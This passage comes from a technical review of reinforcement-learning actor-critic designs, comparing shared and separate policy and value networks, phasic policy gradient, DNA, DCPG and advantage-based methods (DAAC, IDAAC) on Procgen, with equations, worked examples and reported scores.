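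*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) offers a third possibility, reporting that separate networks don't always improve much on shared ones unless the agent collects data from many copies of the environment at once. This seems to make the disagreement harder to explain, because Cobbe and colleagues ran four times as many games in parallel and still found that separation failed.

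Training separate networks with both schedules, in the same program and on the same levels, would show whether the passes are responsible, but none of these works reports that comparison. For now, the safest conclusion is that PPO can learn well on Procgen without a value gradient in the actor, but that this depends on settings nobody has fully identified.

The evidence is more consistent when the input is simple. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robotics tasks to compare more than 50 design choices. They picked settings at random within groups of related choices and compared options by the 95th percentile of their scores, roughly the score to expect from the best of 20 random configurations. Separate networks appeared to do better on four of the five tasks. A wider critic never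 seemed to hurt, but the best width for the actor depended on the task. On HalfCheetah, the best agents had only 16 to 32 units per layer in the actor and 256 in the critic. A fully shared trunk can't have both widths, so part of the benefit may come from choosing them separately. The result fits Cobbe and colleagues' suggestion that sharing matters most for images.

Outside these benchmarks, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that separate networks clearly did better for a language model. In two-player games, which design does better depends on whether they are compared at equal numbers of evaluations or equal computation. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares them using a critic that estimates the value of each action. After 200 million evaluations, agents with separate networks won 61% of their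 games and agents with a shared trunk won 53%. But each evaluation took about twice as much computation with separate networks, and for the same computation, agents with a shared trunk won 80%.

### Separating only the later layers

An agent can also share its early layers and separate the rest. Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2024), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, compared four versions of the 15-layer IMPALA-CNN on all 16 Procgen games:

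| Version | Shared convolutional layers | Total convolutional layers | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 15 | 15 | 3–4 |
| Late separation | 10 | 20 | 3–5 |
| Early separation | 5 | 25 | 3–5 |
| Full separation | 0 | 30 | 5–10 |

Late separation did best on new levels by the interquartile mean (the average over the middle half of runs), though full separation had a slightly higher plain mean. Early separation did worse than late separation, even though it gives the actor and critic more layers of their own. It should have done better if the only thing that mattered was that the two heads have different needs. Nafi and colleagues think early separation harmed the actor's own layers by cutting them off from the value gradient, while the shared layers still received both gradients.

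That explanation supports Cobbe and colleagues, but other results point to the training schedule. Nafi and colleagues' early-separation version improved in most of the four games they tried when they trained its actor and critic in separate phases, with different numbers of passes. Adding an extra head to predict advantages helped in some of the games. Their fully separate version had both additions, so its results can't show whether removing all shared layers works on its own.

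Plunder was the exception to the general pattern, because only full separation worked there. In this game, the agent fires at enemy ships while a bar at the top of the screen counts down to the end of the episode. Nafi and colleagues used heat maps to compare which parts of the image most affected each network. The actor responded to the whole bar with late separation, but to the end of the bar and the enemy ships with full separation. They suggest that the critic's need for the countdown had distorted the actor's features through the shared layers. The bar does predict future reward without showing where to aim, but the maps cover only two moments of play, and the extra head or the separate phases may also have helped.

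Late separation also limits what a critic feature can show about the actor, because the two networks are guaranteed to have the same features only in the first ten convolutional layers, which they share. If a feature first appears in the critic's own five layers, the shared layers must contain the information needed to compute it, but the actor may never compute it.

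## What does phasic policy gradient copy from the critic into the policy network?

Phasic policy gradient (PPG) keeps the actor and critic in separate networks but regularly trains the actor's network to predict value as well, using the same targets as the critic. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as distilling features from the critic into the policy, but PPG doesn't copy weights, features or outputs directly from one network to the other. The critic contributes to the distillation only by helping to compute the value targets.

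The critic's estimates can make up a large part of the targets. PPG computes its targets with GAE at λ = 0.95, which mixes the rewards the agent collected with the critic's estimates for later states. Suppose a coin is the only reward in the game. Ten steps before the coin, 63% of the target's weight falls on the return the agent collected. A hundred steps before it, less than 1% does, and the rest falls on the critic's estimates for the frames in between. If the critic overrates the area near a wall, frames on the way to the wall get targets that are too high, and the policy's trunk learns to predict those targets as well.

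### One cycle of training

The policy network has one trunk with two heads, a policy head and an auxiliary value head. Each head is a single linear layer. The critic has its own trunk and value head. Training alternates between a policy phase and an auxiliary phase.

In the policy phase, the agent collects a batch of frames with its current policy. The policy network is trained for one pass over the batch to improve PPO's clipped objective and the entropy bonus, and the critic is trained for one pass to reduce its squared error. The auxiliary value head is not trained. The program stores each frame with its value target, then collects the next batch. After 32 batches, it has stored about 2.1 million frames.

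The auxiliary phase starts by recording the policy's current action probabilities on all the stored frames. The policy network then makes six passes over them to reduce the average of

½ (V_aux(s) − V_target)² + β · KL(π_old, π)

where V_aux is the output of the auxiliary value head, π_old is the recorded policy and π is the policy as it changes. The critic also makes six more passes over the same frames and targets. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

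KL(π_old, π) = Σₐ π_old(a|s) ln( π_old(a|s) / π(a|s) )

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose the recorded policy jumps with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2. Lowering the probability of jumping to 0.78 gives a penalty of 0.0012, while lowering it to 0.6 gives 0.092. Cobbe and colleagues rescale rewards so that returns have a variance of about 1, so a value head that always predicts the average return has a loss of about 0.5. The penalty for the small shift is about 0.2% of that loss, and the penalty for the large one is about 18%. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to where it was while still allowing small changes.

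These are the main default settings:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Frames per batch | 65,536 |
| Batches per policy phase | 32 |
| Policy passes over each batch | 1 |
| Critic passes over each batch | 1 |
| Passes in the auxiliary phase | 6 |
| Weight of the KL penalty, β | 1 |
| Updates per pass in the policy phase | 8 |
| Updates per pass in the auxiliary phase | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 |

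A run of 100 million frames contains fewer than 48 full PPG cycles. In each cycle, the policy network's trunk gets 256 updates from the policy objective and 3,072 from the auxiliary phase, or 12 times as many. Most of the trunk's updates therefore come from a loss that trains it to predict value.

These settings don't fully specify the algorithm. CleanRL's *Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG)*, the documentation for an independent implementation, notes that the original code has several details that the paper doesn't mention but that were important for reproducing the results.

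### Value information that the policy does not yet use

An auxiliary phase trains the policy network's trunk to predict value while keeping the action probabilities nearly unchanged. Right after this phase, the trunk should predict value better than before, although the agent behaves almost exactly as it did. The policy network can therefore encode value information before the policy uses it.

Most directions in which the trunk's last-layer features can move leave the action probabilities unchanged, so the value loss can add information in those directions without increasing the KL divergence. It can also change features that the policy uses, as long as the policy head's weights change to compensate.

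Later policy updates may put the new information to use. The plain policy gradient changes the policy head's weight matrix W in the direction

Â (eₐ − π) hᵀ

where h is the list of features. If a feature is zero on every frame, its weights in the policy head get no gradient. Now suppose an auxiliary phase creates a feature that is large when a coin is close. From then on, every frame with a nearby coin can change that feature's weights. If jumping tends to have a positive advantage near coins, the changes add up and the feature starts to make jumping likelier. If the advantages have nothing to do with coins, the changes cancel on average and the feature continues to affect only the value.

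Policy updates can also weaken or overwrite a feature that only helps to predict value, before the next auxiliary phase rebuilds it. The value loss doesn't reach the policy's trunk during a policy phase, so nothing in the objective preserves such a feature.

PPG therefore lets researchers study when a policy begins to use a feature. They could save the policy network before an auxiliary phase, after it, and at the end of the next policy phase. If a probe for coins becomes more accurate during the auxiliary phase, but removing the coin feature affects the agent's actions only after the next policy phase, then the network gained the information before the policy used it. The copy saved before the auxiliary phase is an important control, because the policy may already have had a coin feature and used it. Cobbe and colleagues measured scores rather than features, so their results don't show how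 often this sequence occurs.

The KL penalty also applies only to the stored frames. The same change to the trunk could shift the action probabilities much further on new levels, so a test of whether an auxiliary phase left behaviour unchanged should include new levels.

### Three value readings from one agent

A researcher can get three different value readings from a two-network PPG agent:

| Reading | Trunk it reads | When its weights last changed | What an accurate reading shows |
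|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's output | Critic's | Latest batch | The critic encodes value |
| Auxiliary value head | Policy's | Last auxiliary phase | The policy's trunk encodes value in a form the old head can still read |
| Newly trained probe | Policy's | After the researcher saves the agent | The policy's trunk encodes value now |

Of the three readings, only the critic's output enters the advantage estimates, and it comes from a trunk that the policy doesn't use. The auxiliary head takes its input from the policy's trunk, and Cobbe and colleagues use it only to train that trunk. None of the three readings shows that the policy uses the information.

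The auxiliary head's value predictions become outdated during a policy phase. Up to 256 policy updates change the head's input features while its own weights stay the same. The policy also improves, so the same state may now be worth more. Poor predictions near the end of a policy phase therefore don't necessarily mean that the policy's trunk has lost its value information. The trunk may still hold that information in a different combination of features, or the head may be predicting returns for an earlier policy.

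A new probe, trained on returns collected with the current policy, can distinguish between these possibilities. If it predicts well on frames it wasn't trained on, the policy's trunk still contains the information and only the old head is out of date. The probe should also be tested on new levels, since one that succeeds only on the training levels may rely on features that identify them. A second probe, trained to predict the critic's output instead of the returns, would show whether the trunk has enough information to reproduce that output, including its mistakes.

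The auxiliary head's output therefore depends partly on when the agent was saved. The head and a newly trained probe should largely agree right after an auxiliary phase, but they may disagree thirty batches later, even if the trunk still holds just as much information about value.

PPG also has a single-network variant with about half as many parameters. It has one trunk and one value head, which serves as the critic. In the policy phase, a stop-gradient blocks the value loss at the last shared layer, so the value head learns from each batch without changing the trunk. In the auxiliary phase, the value loss also updates the trunk, and the KL penalty again limits changes to the policy. The variant scored almost as well as the two-network version, although Cobbe and colleagues had worried that the value head might learn badly with its gradient blocked. They think it did well because the value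 loss still reaches the whole network in each auxiliary phase.

In this variant, the critic also computes its output from the policy's trunk. That output becomes less outdated than the auxiliary head's, because the value head keeps learning during policy phases and can adjust as the trunk's features change.

Garcin and colleagues also trained both versions and found that they learned somewhat different features. The policy's trunk captured 70% of the level information available in its frames in the one-network version and 76% in the two-network version. It captured 86% and 94% of the available value information, respectively, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

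### More passes, longer gaps and more varied frames

Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of passes in the auxiliary phase from 1 to 9. More passes generally helped, with little further gain beyond about 6. Each extra pass trains both networks, so the benefit could come from better features in the policy's trunk or from a more accurate critic that makes the advantage estimates less noisy.

To separate the effect of feature sharing from that of the critic's extra training, "Phasic Policy Gradient" moved the extra training into the policy phase, so only the policy network trained in the auxiliary phase. This version did almost as well, which fits the paper's view that on Procgen, feature sharing matters more than the critic's accuracy. But this is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the critic still got extra training, only at a different time.

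Cobbe and colleagues also varied the number of batches between auxiliary phases from 2 to 32. Scores were lower when auxiliary phases came too often. They suspected that each phase slightly interferes with the policy despite the KL penalty, and that frequent phases make this worse.

However, running the auxiliary phase more often also made the data in each phase less varied. The program empties its store of frames after each auxiliary phase, so with a gap of 2 batches it distils from about 131,000 frames at a time instead of 2.1 million. The network still makes six passes over each frame, but each phase covers a narrower range of experience and past policies. The lower scores could come from the higher frequency, the reduced variety, or both.

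In *PPG Reloaded* (2023), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested these explanations on all 16 Procgen games. They matched PPG's usual performance with frequent distillation and few passes over the value data, as long as they kept the data as diverse and the policy regularisation as strong as before. The KL penalty provides this regularisation in the auxiliary phase. They also reduced the computation to about that of PPO. Long gaps between auxiliary phases therefore seem to have helped mainly by supplying more varied frames. Regularisation also mattered, which suggests that Cobbe and colleagues were right to worry about disturbing the policy, even if spacing out the phases isn't the only remedy.

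Garcin and colleagues repeated part of this work and measured what the policy's trunk encoded. They wanted to explain two of their own results that seemed to contradict each other. PPO improved when they separated its networks, which removes the value loss from the actor's trunk. But PPG also improved on PPO, even though its trunk receives four times as many value updates as the trunk of a shared PPO agent.

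Garcin and colleagues varied the amount of data used in each auxiliary phase and measured how much information the policy's trunk contained about level identity and about value. The rise in level information came mainly from the additional updates. Value information and scores rose only when the distillation used large, varied batches. They conclude that varied data lead the trunk to learn value features that work across levels, and that these features are an important reason for PPG's success.

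Their conclusion is plausible, but the two measurements don't prove it. Suppose larger batches raise the value information by 0.2 nats and leave the level information unchanged. The trunk may have gained 0.2 nats of value information that is useful within each level, or it may have gained 0.2 nats of level-specific value information and lost 0.2 nats of level information unrelated to value, such as the colour of a background. Measuring the value information that remains once the level is known, or testing a value probe on new levels, would help tell these cases apart.

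PPG's policy trunk also holds a lot of level information, considering how well PPG generalises, and it extracts a much larger share of that information than the separate PPO actor does. A PPG actor can therefore contain many markers for particular levels and still play well on new levels, perhaps because its policy doesn't use most of those markers. The PPG actor extracted only a slightly larger share of value information than the PPO actor, but both shares were too close to 100% to show how much distillation contributed.

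Predicting value may not be essential to the benefit, either. Garcin and colleagues also trained the actor's trunk to predict how the game moves from one frame to the next. This improved scores for algorithms that distil from large batches, but not for PPO. Randomly changing the images, which also makes the data more varied, helped all the algorithms they tested. They suggest that the actor gains more from learning information that holds across levels than from learning about any particular quantity. If so, PPG could work well even if the value forecast itself were of little use to the policy, because many features that support the forecast, such as the positions of enemies, also help in choosing actions.

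### DNA copies the critic's predictions

Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, introduced an algorithm that does copy the critic's outputs. The name stands for dual network architecture. Like PPG, DNA has a separate critic and a policy network with a second value head. After every batch, it trains the policy, then the critic, and then the policy network's value head, using the loss

(V_policy(s) − V_critic(s))² + β · KL(π_old, π)

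averaged over the latest batch. V_policy is the output of the policy network's value head and V_critic is the critic's current output. The gradient changes only the policy network.

Aitchison and Sweetser were motivated by a difference in noise between the policy's gradient and the critic's. A training batch gives only a noisy estimate of the true gradient. On three Atari games, they estimated that at the end of training the noise was 220.5 times as long as the true gradient for the policy and 17.5 times as long for the critic. They took this to suggest that the critic should learn without interference from the policy gradient and then pass some of what it had learned to the policy. The critic's outputs are also less noisy targets than the returns, because a given critic always assigns the same number to the same frame.

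A high correlation between the two value outputs of a DNA agent is unsurprising, since the loss trains one to match the other. The correlation doesn't show that either output is accurate. If the critic overestimates the value of being near a wall, the policy network learns to overestimate it too. But the agreement does show that the policy's trunk contains enough information to reproduce the critic's readings on the frames compared. The readings of a separate PPO critic don't show this about its actor.

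But the policy network can reproduce the critic's output without the critic's features. When Aitchison and Sweetser trained the policy network's features to match the critic's directly, it did worse than with no distillation. It did better than with no distillation when the target was the critic's value output or a random projection into 16 dimensions. These comparisons used one run of each method on three games, so they are only suggestive. They fit the evidence that an actor and a critic work best with partly different features, and they are another hint that a useful distillation target doesn't have to be value.

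DNA also gained less from distillation than from two of its other changes. On a set of five Atari games, removing distillation lowered the score from 252 to 226, or about 10%. Using the same batch size for every update lowered it by about 23%, and using the same λ for the policy and the critic lowered it by about 24%. With all of DNA's changes removed, the PPO agent scored 81. A DNA actor can therefore play well even if it receives only advantage estimates from the critic.

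DNA beat PPG by a wide margin on the five Atari games but scored lower in Procgen's hard setting, where the average normalised scores were 0.75 for PPG, 0.65 for DNA and 0.49 for PPO. Aitchison and Sweetser had expected this, because DNA distils from a single batch, whereas PPG's large store of frames covers many more levels. The result is consistent with *PPG Reloaded* on the value of varied data. The comparison is limited, however, because DNA had only one run per game and the PPG score came from Cobbe and colleagues, whose version of PPO also scored higher (0.58 rather than 0.49).

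### DCPG holds the critic back

Delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), which Moon, Lee and Song introduced in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, returns to one trunk with a policy head and a value head. In the auxiliary phase, it trains the value head and trunk on stored targets while a KL penalty preserves the policy, much as single-network PPG does. The difference is in the policy phase. There, DCPG doesn't train the value head on new targets. It adds the penalty

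½ (V(s) − V_old(s))²

where V_old is the value output from before the policy phase. The policy can improve, but the value output has to stay where it was. The value targets therefore affect the trunk only in auxiliary phases. In policy phases, the trunk receives the policy gradient and a second gradient that preserves old value predictions.

Between auxiliary phases, DCPG's output goes out of date more predictably than that of PPG's auxiliary head. As the trunk changes, the output of PPG's head can drift in any direction because no loss corrects it. DCPG's penalty keeps its output close to a forecast made at the last auxiliary phase.

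Aitchison and Sweetser point out a further source of delay in PPG's targets, which come from all the policies since the last auxiliary phase. A network that fits them learns roughly the average value under those policies. DCPG's targets have the same property. Suppose the true value of a state rises steadily from 2 to 4 between two auxiliary phases and from 4 to 6 before the next one. If the targets are accurate, the agent visits the state equally often throughout, and each network fits its latest targets fully, the readings around the last of these phases are:

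| Reading | Just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 6 |
| PPG, critic | 6 | 5 |
| PPG, auxiliary value head | 3, plus any drift | 5 |
| DNA, value head on the policy network | 6 | 6 |
| DCPG, value head | 3 | 5 |

DNA has no separate auxiliary phase and trains its value head to match the critic after every batch. PPG's critic can become more out of date during an auxiliary phase, because it trains on older targets again. In DCPG, a reading of 3 may mean only that the policy has become much better in this state since the last auxiliary phase. The gap closes once the policy stops improving.

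Moon and colleagues observed this pattern in trained agents, where DCPG's predictions at the starting frames of the training levels were below the true values early in training and caught up later. They regard the early underestimates as useful. When they discouraged large value estimates in PPG, by lowering the discount factor or penalising the size of the outputs, average scores rose on both training and test levels. But on BigFish, the predictions then levelled off too soon. They delayed the critic to keep the estimates low early on without limiting them permanently.

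They also wanted to reduce memorisation, which they measured by the critic's stiffness. Let g be the gradient of the value loss on one frame and g′ the gradient on another. The stiffness is the cosine of the angle between them,

g·g′ / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖)

averaged over many pairs. If it is high, an update that corrects the value of one frame usually helps with others too. If it is low, the network has to learn each frame more or less separately. PPG's critic became less stiff as the number of training levels increased to 200, and DCPG's value function was stiffer than PPG's. This makes a DCPG feature a little more likely to represent something that holds across levels, although stiffness describes how the network learns and doesn't identify any particular feature.

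On new Procgen levels, with PPO's score set to 100, PPG averaged 160 and DCPG averaged 185. DCPG did better than PPG on BigFish (23.1 versus 16.4) but worse on CaveFlyer (6.3 versus 7.7). On CoinRun, it did slightly worse than both PPG and PPO.

Delaying the critic changes both the advantage estimates and the trunk's features, so either could have improved the scores. Moon and colleagues therefore added a separate critic, trained as often as PPG's, and calculated advantages from it alone. The delayed value head remained on the policy's trunk only to shape its features. This version still did better than PPG on new levels. Its advantage estimates came from the same kind of critic as PPG's, so the improvement probably came from the features that delayed value training gave the policy.

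This is some of the best evidence that value training can improve an actor through its features as well as through better advantages. But it concerns the trunk as a whole, and doesn't show that the policy uses any particular feature that raises the delayed head's output.

Garcin and colleagues also did not find that DCPG removes level information from the actor. In their single-trunk version, the trunk extracted 78% of the available level information, compared with 70% in single-network PPG. Their DCPG agents scored about 10% below the published results on new levels, so the original agents may differ somewhat. Evidently, a value head that memorises less can still share a trunk with many features that identify levels. A researcher who finds such a feature in DCPG would have to check separately whether the value output and the policy depend on it.

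## What can an advantage head tell us that a value head cannot?

A value head gives one number for a frame, whichever action the agent takes next, so it can't show which action the agent prefers. An advantage head estimates how much better a particular action is than the policy's average, which relates much more closely to the actor's choice. Raileanu and Fergus put an advantage head on the policy network in DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), which they proposed in response to the policy-value asymmetry.

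### One trunk for the policy and the advantage

DAAC has two networks with no parameters in common. One is an ordinary critic. The other has a trunk with two heads, one for the action probabilities and one for the advantage. On Procgen, training adjusts this second network to maximise

J_policy + 0.01 · S − 0.25 · L_A

where J_policy is PPO's clipped objective, S is the entropy of the action probabilities, and L_A is the average of

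(A(s, a) − Â)²

Here A(s, a) is the head's output for the recorded action and Â is the GAE estimate, which the program computes from the critic's outputs. The same Â appears in J_policy. The policy's trunk therefore never receives a gradient from a value loss.

After each batch of 16,384 frames, the policy network trains for one pass over the data, and the critic then trains for nine. The critic's targets are the discounted rewards that the agent went on to collect. Over 25 million steps, the policy network gets about 12,000 updates and the critic about 110,000. Raileanu and Fergus chose the numbers of passes by search, and nine was the most they tried for the critic. Unlike PPG, DAAC has no auxiliary phase and no KL penalty, so the advantage loss and the policy objective change the trunk in the same update.

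The paper writes the head's output as A(s, a) but doesn't say how the action enters, and this affects what the head can express. Suppose it has a separate row of weights uₐ for each action. Its output for action a is then uₐ·h, where h is the list of features, and it can rate jumping above waiting in one state and below it in another. Now suppose instead that the program appends a marker for the action to the features and feeds both to a single linear layer. The output is then

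u·h + bₐ

and the difference between jumping and waiting is the same in every state. Such a head could not represent the fact that jumping is good only near a saw. Its error would also always move the features along the same direction u, as a value head's error does. A hidden layer after the marker would remove this restriction. Anyone who wants to read a DAAC agent's advantage head should therefore check its design in the code first.

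### Why advantages lie closer to behaviour

Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999, is a way of changing an agent's rewards that makes the difference between values and advantages precise. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with Φ = 0 once the episode is over, and add

γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

to the reward at each step. With discounting, the additions over an episode are

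[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The return from a state s therefore falls by Φ(s), whatever the agent does afterwards. If Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s, the new quantities are

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

A′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − V′(s) = A(s, a)

For example, suppose that a state offers a short route and a long one to a goal worth 10, and that the policy picks each with probability 0.5. Let Φ be 5 in every state before the end:

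| | Short route | Long route | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values, original rewards | 9.76 | 9.51 | 9.635 |
| Action values, shaped rewards | 4.76 | 4.51 | 4.635 |
| Advantages, either way | +0.125 | −0.125 | |

With γ = 0.999, this shaping subtracts 0.005 from the agent's reward on every step except the last, where it subtracts 5. A longer episode has more of the small penalties but discounts the large one more heavily, so the discounted total is always exactly 5.

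The shaping needn't change how the agent learns, either. If the critic's outputs fall by exactly Φ, the new temporal-difference residual is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the old residual. Every GAE estimate and every policy update then stays the same. Two agents with separate networks could go through identical training and act identically, while their critics' readings differed by Φ in every state. In a shared-trunk agent, the shift would matter more, because the trunk would have to supply features for predicting Φ.

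Φ can be any function of the state, such as one that is high near coins or low in levels with a blue background. Part of a value therefore depends only on the state, and nobody can recover that part from the agent's behaviour, even by watching every action the agent would take. Someone who knows the rewards can still work out the correct value for a given policy, so a critic's output isn't arbitrary. But a feature that raises the value may change only the part that doesn't affect the choice of action.

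Most extra rewards don't cancel like this. In *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) added exploration bonuses to DAAC, such as rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses can change the advantages and the best policy. Their critic has two outputs, one for the task's rewards alone and one for the total with bonuses. The policy learns to maximise the total, so the first output doesn't predict the actor's objective.

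### Level length in the advantage

The derivation explains most of why Raileanu and Fergus expected advantages to cause less memorisation. If an optimal agent is certain to reach the goal, and waiting delays it by exactly one step, then waiting turns a value of V into γV, so its advantage is −(1 − γ)V. The starting values in the two Ninja levels differ by 0.25, but the advantage of waiting is −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one, a difference a thousand times smaller. Raileanu and Fergus plotted the true advantage of waiting in these levels and a PPO agent's estimate of it, and each was about the same in both levels.

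However, the advantage head learns from estimates, which can depend on the level even when the true advantage hardly does. Suppose a critic gives the two Ninja levels the same value at the start and distinguishes them only ten steps later. Its forecast then jumps by about 0.13, up in the short level and down in the long one. With λ = 0.95, GAE includes 59% of this jump, or about 0.075, in the advantage estimate for the opening action. This is several times the true advantage of waiting, and an advantage head could predict it only by distinguishing the levels.

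A critic that has memorised the levels doesn't make this correction. DAAC's critic seems to have memorised them, since its output on the example levels rose almost linearly through the episode, much like that of PPO trained on 200 levels. The critic's memorisation may therefore help keep level information out of the advantage targets. If so, separating the networks would help both by keeping the critic's features out of the policy's trunk and by letting the critic memorise enough to supply such targets. Raileanu and Fergus didn't test the second effect, and acknowledged having no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

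"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" compared outputs over single episodes in CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper. DAAC's predicted advantage showed no clear trend, whereas the values from PPO and PPG rose steadily. This is weak evidence about what the trunk's features encode, because the true advantage stays close to zero throughout the level when a good policy takes its usual action. An accurate advantage head would therefore give a flat curve even if the trunk encoded the exact number of steps left.

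### What the head learns from

One benefit of an advantage head on the policy's trunk over a separate critic is that any information in its output must also be present in the actor's features. Showing that the policy uses that information requires further evidence, and two properties of the training data make the head's readings harder to interpret.

The head only receives a target for the action that the agent took. In the earlier example, jumping led to an average return of 7.2 and waiting to 1.2. If these figures stay fixed while the policy improves, the advantages change as follows:

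| Probability of jumping | Value | Advantage of jumping | Advantage of waiting | Targets for waiting per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.20 | +3.00 | −3.00 | 500 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | +1.20 | −4.80 | 200 |
| 0.98 | 7.08 | +0.12 | −5.88 | 20 |

As the policy becomes more certain, the advantage of its favourite action approaches zero, and the head gets less evidence about the alternative. Jumping still matters when its reading is only +0.12, because the difference between the two actions is 6 in every row. The head's estimates for both actions must be accurate to recover this difference, but for an action that the policy almost never takes, the output may be little more than a guess based on other states.

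The same estimates also train the policy. If the critic overrates the state that follows a jump, the policy update makes jumping more likely, and the advantage loss raises the head's output for jumping. The two heads then agree because both learned from the critic's mistake. A high correlation between an advantage head and the action probabilities is therefore partly a result of training both on the same estimates. Disagreement would be more surprising, but it could happen simply because the policy reflects updates from the whole of training, while the head tracks recent estimates.

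The outputs can also include a part that depends only on the state. True advantages sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, but nothing in DAAC's loss requires this of the head. At λ = 1, the target is the return minus the critic's value, so a head that fits its targets perfectly learns

Q(s, a) − V_critic(s)

The policy-weighted average of these outputs is the true value minus the critic's value. Suppose the critic outputs 5 in a state whose true value is 6, and the policy jumps with probability 0.8 and otherwise waits. The head's outputs are then +2.2 for jumping and −3.8 for waiting. Their average is +1, the critic's error, and subtracting it gives the true advantages of +1.2 and −4.8. At λ = 0.95 the average mixes errors from several states, but subtracting it still removes the part that can't affect the choice of action. A researcher looking for features that affect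 behaviour should subtract the average before attributing the head's output to anything in the trunk.

### An adversary that tries to put frames in order

IDAAC (invariant decoupled advantage actor-critic) adds a third network to DAAC, called the discriminator. It receives the policy trunk's features for two frames from the same episode and outputs the probability D that the first frame came before the second. Training pulls in two directions. The discriminator learns to get the order right while the trunk stays fixed. The trunk then learns to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible, with the discriminator fixed, by reducing

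−½ ln D − ½ ln(1 − D)

This loss is smallest at D = 0.5, where it equals 0.69. If the discriminator is 90% confident, whether it is right or wrong, the loss is 1.20. On Procgen, Raileanu and Fergus gave it a weight of 0.001, the smallest they tried. On continuous-control tasks, they used 0.1.

If the features of the actor's trunk don't show which of two frames came first, they can't track progress through the level, so they can't encode how many steps remain. The loss that discourages the trunk from encoding frame order isn't applied to the critic, so the critic can still encode the number of steps left. In an IDAAC agent, a critic feature that rises steadily through the episode is therefore a particularly poor guide to the actor.

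The adversarial loss penalises features that help order two frames from the same episode. A feature that stays constant throughout the episode, such as an unchanging background colour, doesn't help with this, so the trunk can keep it without penalty even if it identifies the level perfectly. Raileanu and Fergus describe the resulting features as invariant to the task instance, but the loss penalises information about time within an episode. In games where the background pattern varies along the level, it also penalises information that identifies the level.

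The adversarial loss also penalises information that the policy needs. In Heist, the agent has to keep track of which keys it has collected, and of two frames from the same episode, the one with more keys must be the later one. An actor that fully fooled the discriminator therefore couldn't encode which keys it holds. With a weight of 0.001, the policy objective can easily outweigh the adversarial loss, which may be why such a small weight worked best. The small weight may also leave a good deal of timing information in place. Fooling one discriminator doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a newly trained probe might find it in another form.

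Raileanu and Fergus didn't train such a probe, but they measured how the networks responded to a change of background. They took 1,000 frames from 20 training levels in each of three games and made 10 versions of each frame with other backgrounds. The policy network's final features changed less in DAAC and IDAAC than in PPO and PPG. The advantages that DAAC and IDAAC predict also changed less than the values that PPO and PPG predict. But they measured the raw size of the change, and advantages usually vary over a much smaller range than values, so some of the difference would appear even if both heads were equally sensitive. Changes in the action probabilities showed no significant difference between methods. Raileanu and Fergus called that comparison inconclusive because several Procgen actions have the same effect, so the probabilities can change without changing what the agent does.

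### Scores in 2021

In Procgen's easy setting, Raileanu and Fergus ran each agent 10 times per game. With PPO's score set to 100, the averages were:

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC (trained on altered images) | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

On new levels, DAAC and IDAAC had the best averages reported at the time. IDAAC's lead over DAAC is far smaller than the standard deviation of about 6 points. PPG is clearly ahead on training levels, although the paper's text claims the lead there too.

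The averages hide large differences between games. On new levels, IDAAC scored 18.5 on BigFish against PPG's 11.2, and 8.3 on Climber against 2.8. PPG did better on StarPilot (47.2 to 37.0) and Chaser (9.8 to 6.8). In Maze, DAAC and PPO both scored 5.5 on new levels, so DAAC's much smaller gap between training and test scores came only from its lower training score (6.6 to PPO's 9.1).

The gains also don't match the explanation very closely. Raileanu and Fergus illustrated the asymmetry with Ninja, but DAAC scored only 6.8 there, compared with 5.9 for PPO. In Plunder, DAAC scored 20.7 and PPO 5.2. Plunder has no goal to reach, and its countdown bar is always in view, so a critic can predict the end of the episode without memorising the level. Nafi and colleagues' explanation, that the countdown distorts the actor's features, may fit Plunder better.

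Raileanu and Fergus also tested agents on three simulated control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging it up, and catching a ball in a cup) with distracting videos in the background. They used 80% of the videos for training and the rest for testing. DAAC and IDAAC scored significantly higher than PPO, PPG and UCB-DrAC with both natural and synthetic videos. Episodes in these tasks all have the same length, so the benefit can't have come from ignoring differences in length. The program picks a video at the start of each episode, which lets the critic associate particular videos with high or low returns. Keeping the value loss away from the actor's trunk would also help keep the actor from learning these associations.

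Raileanu and Fergus compared DAAC with two ablations, with five runs each. DVAC keeps the separate critic and the training schedule but replaces the advantage head with a value head. AAC is PPO with a shared trunk and an extra advantage head. DAAC did substantially better than both in most Procgen games, and about as well in CaveFlyer and Maze. The comparison with DVAC is more informative because it changes only what the second head predicts. It suggests that at this batch size an advantage head is better for the policy than a value head, but it can't show that an advantage head is better than no second head. They didn't include that version in the ablations because Cobbe and colleagues had reported that fully separate networks failed on Procgen.

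### Later tests of both additions

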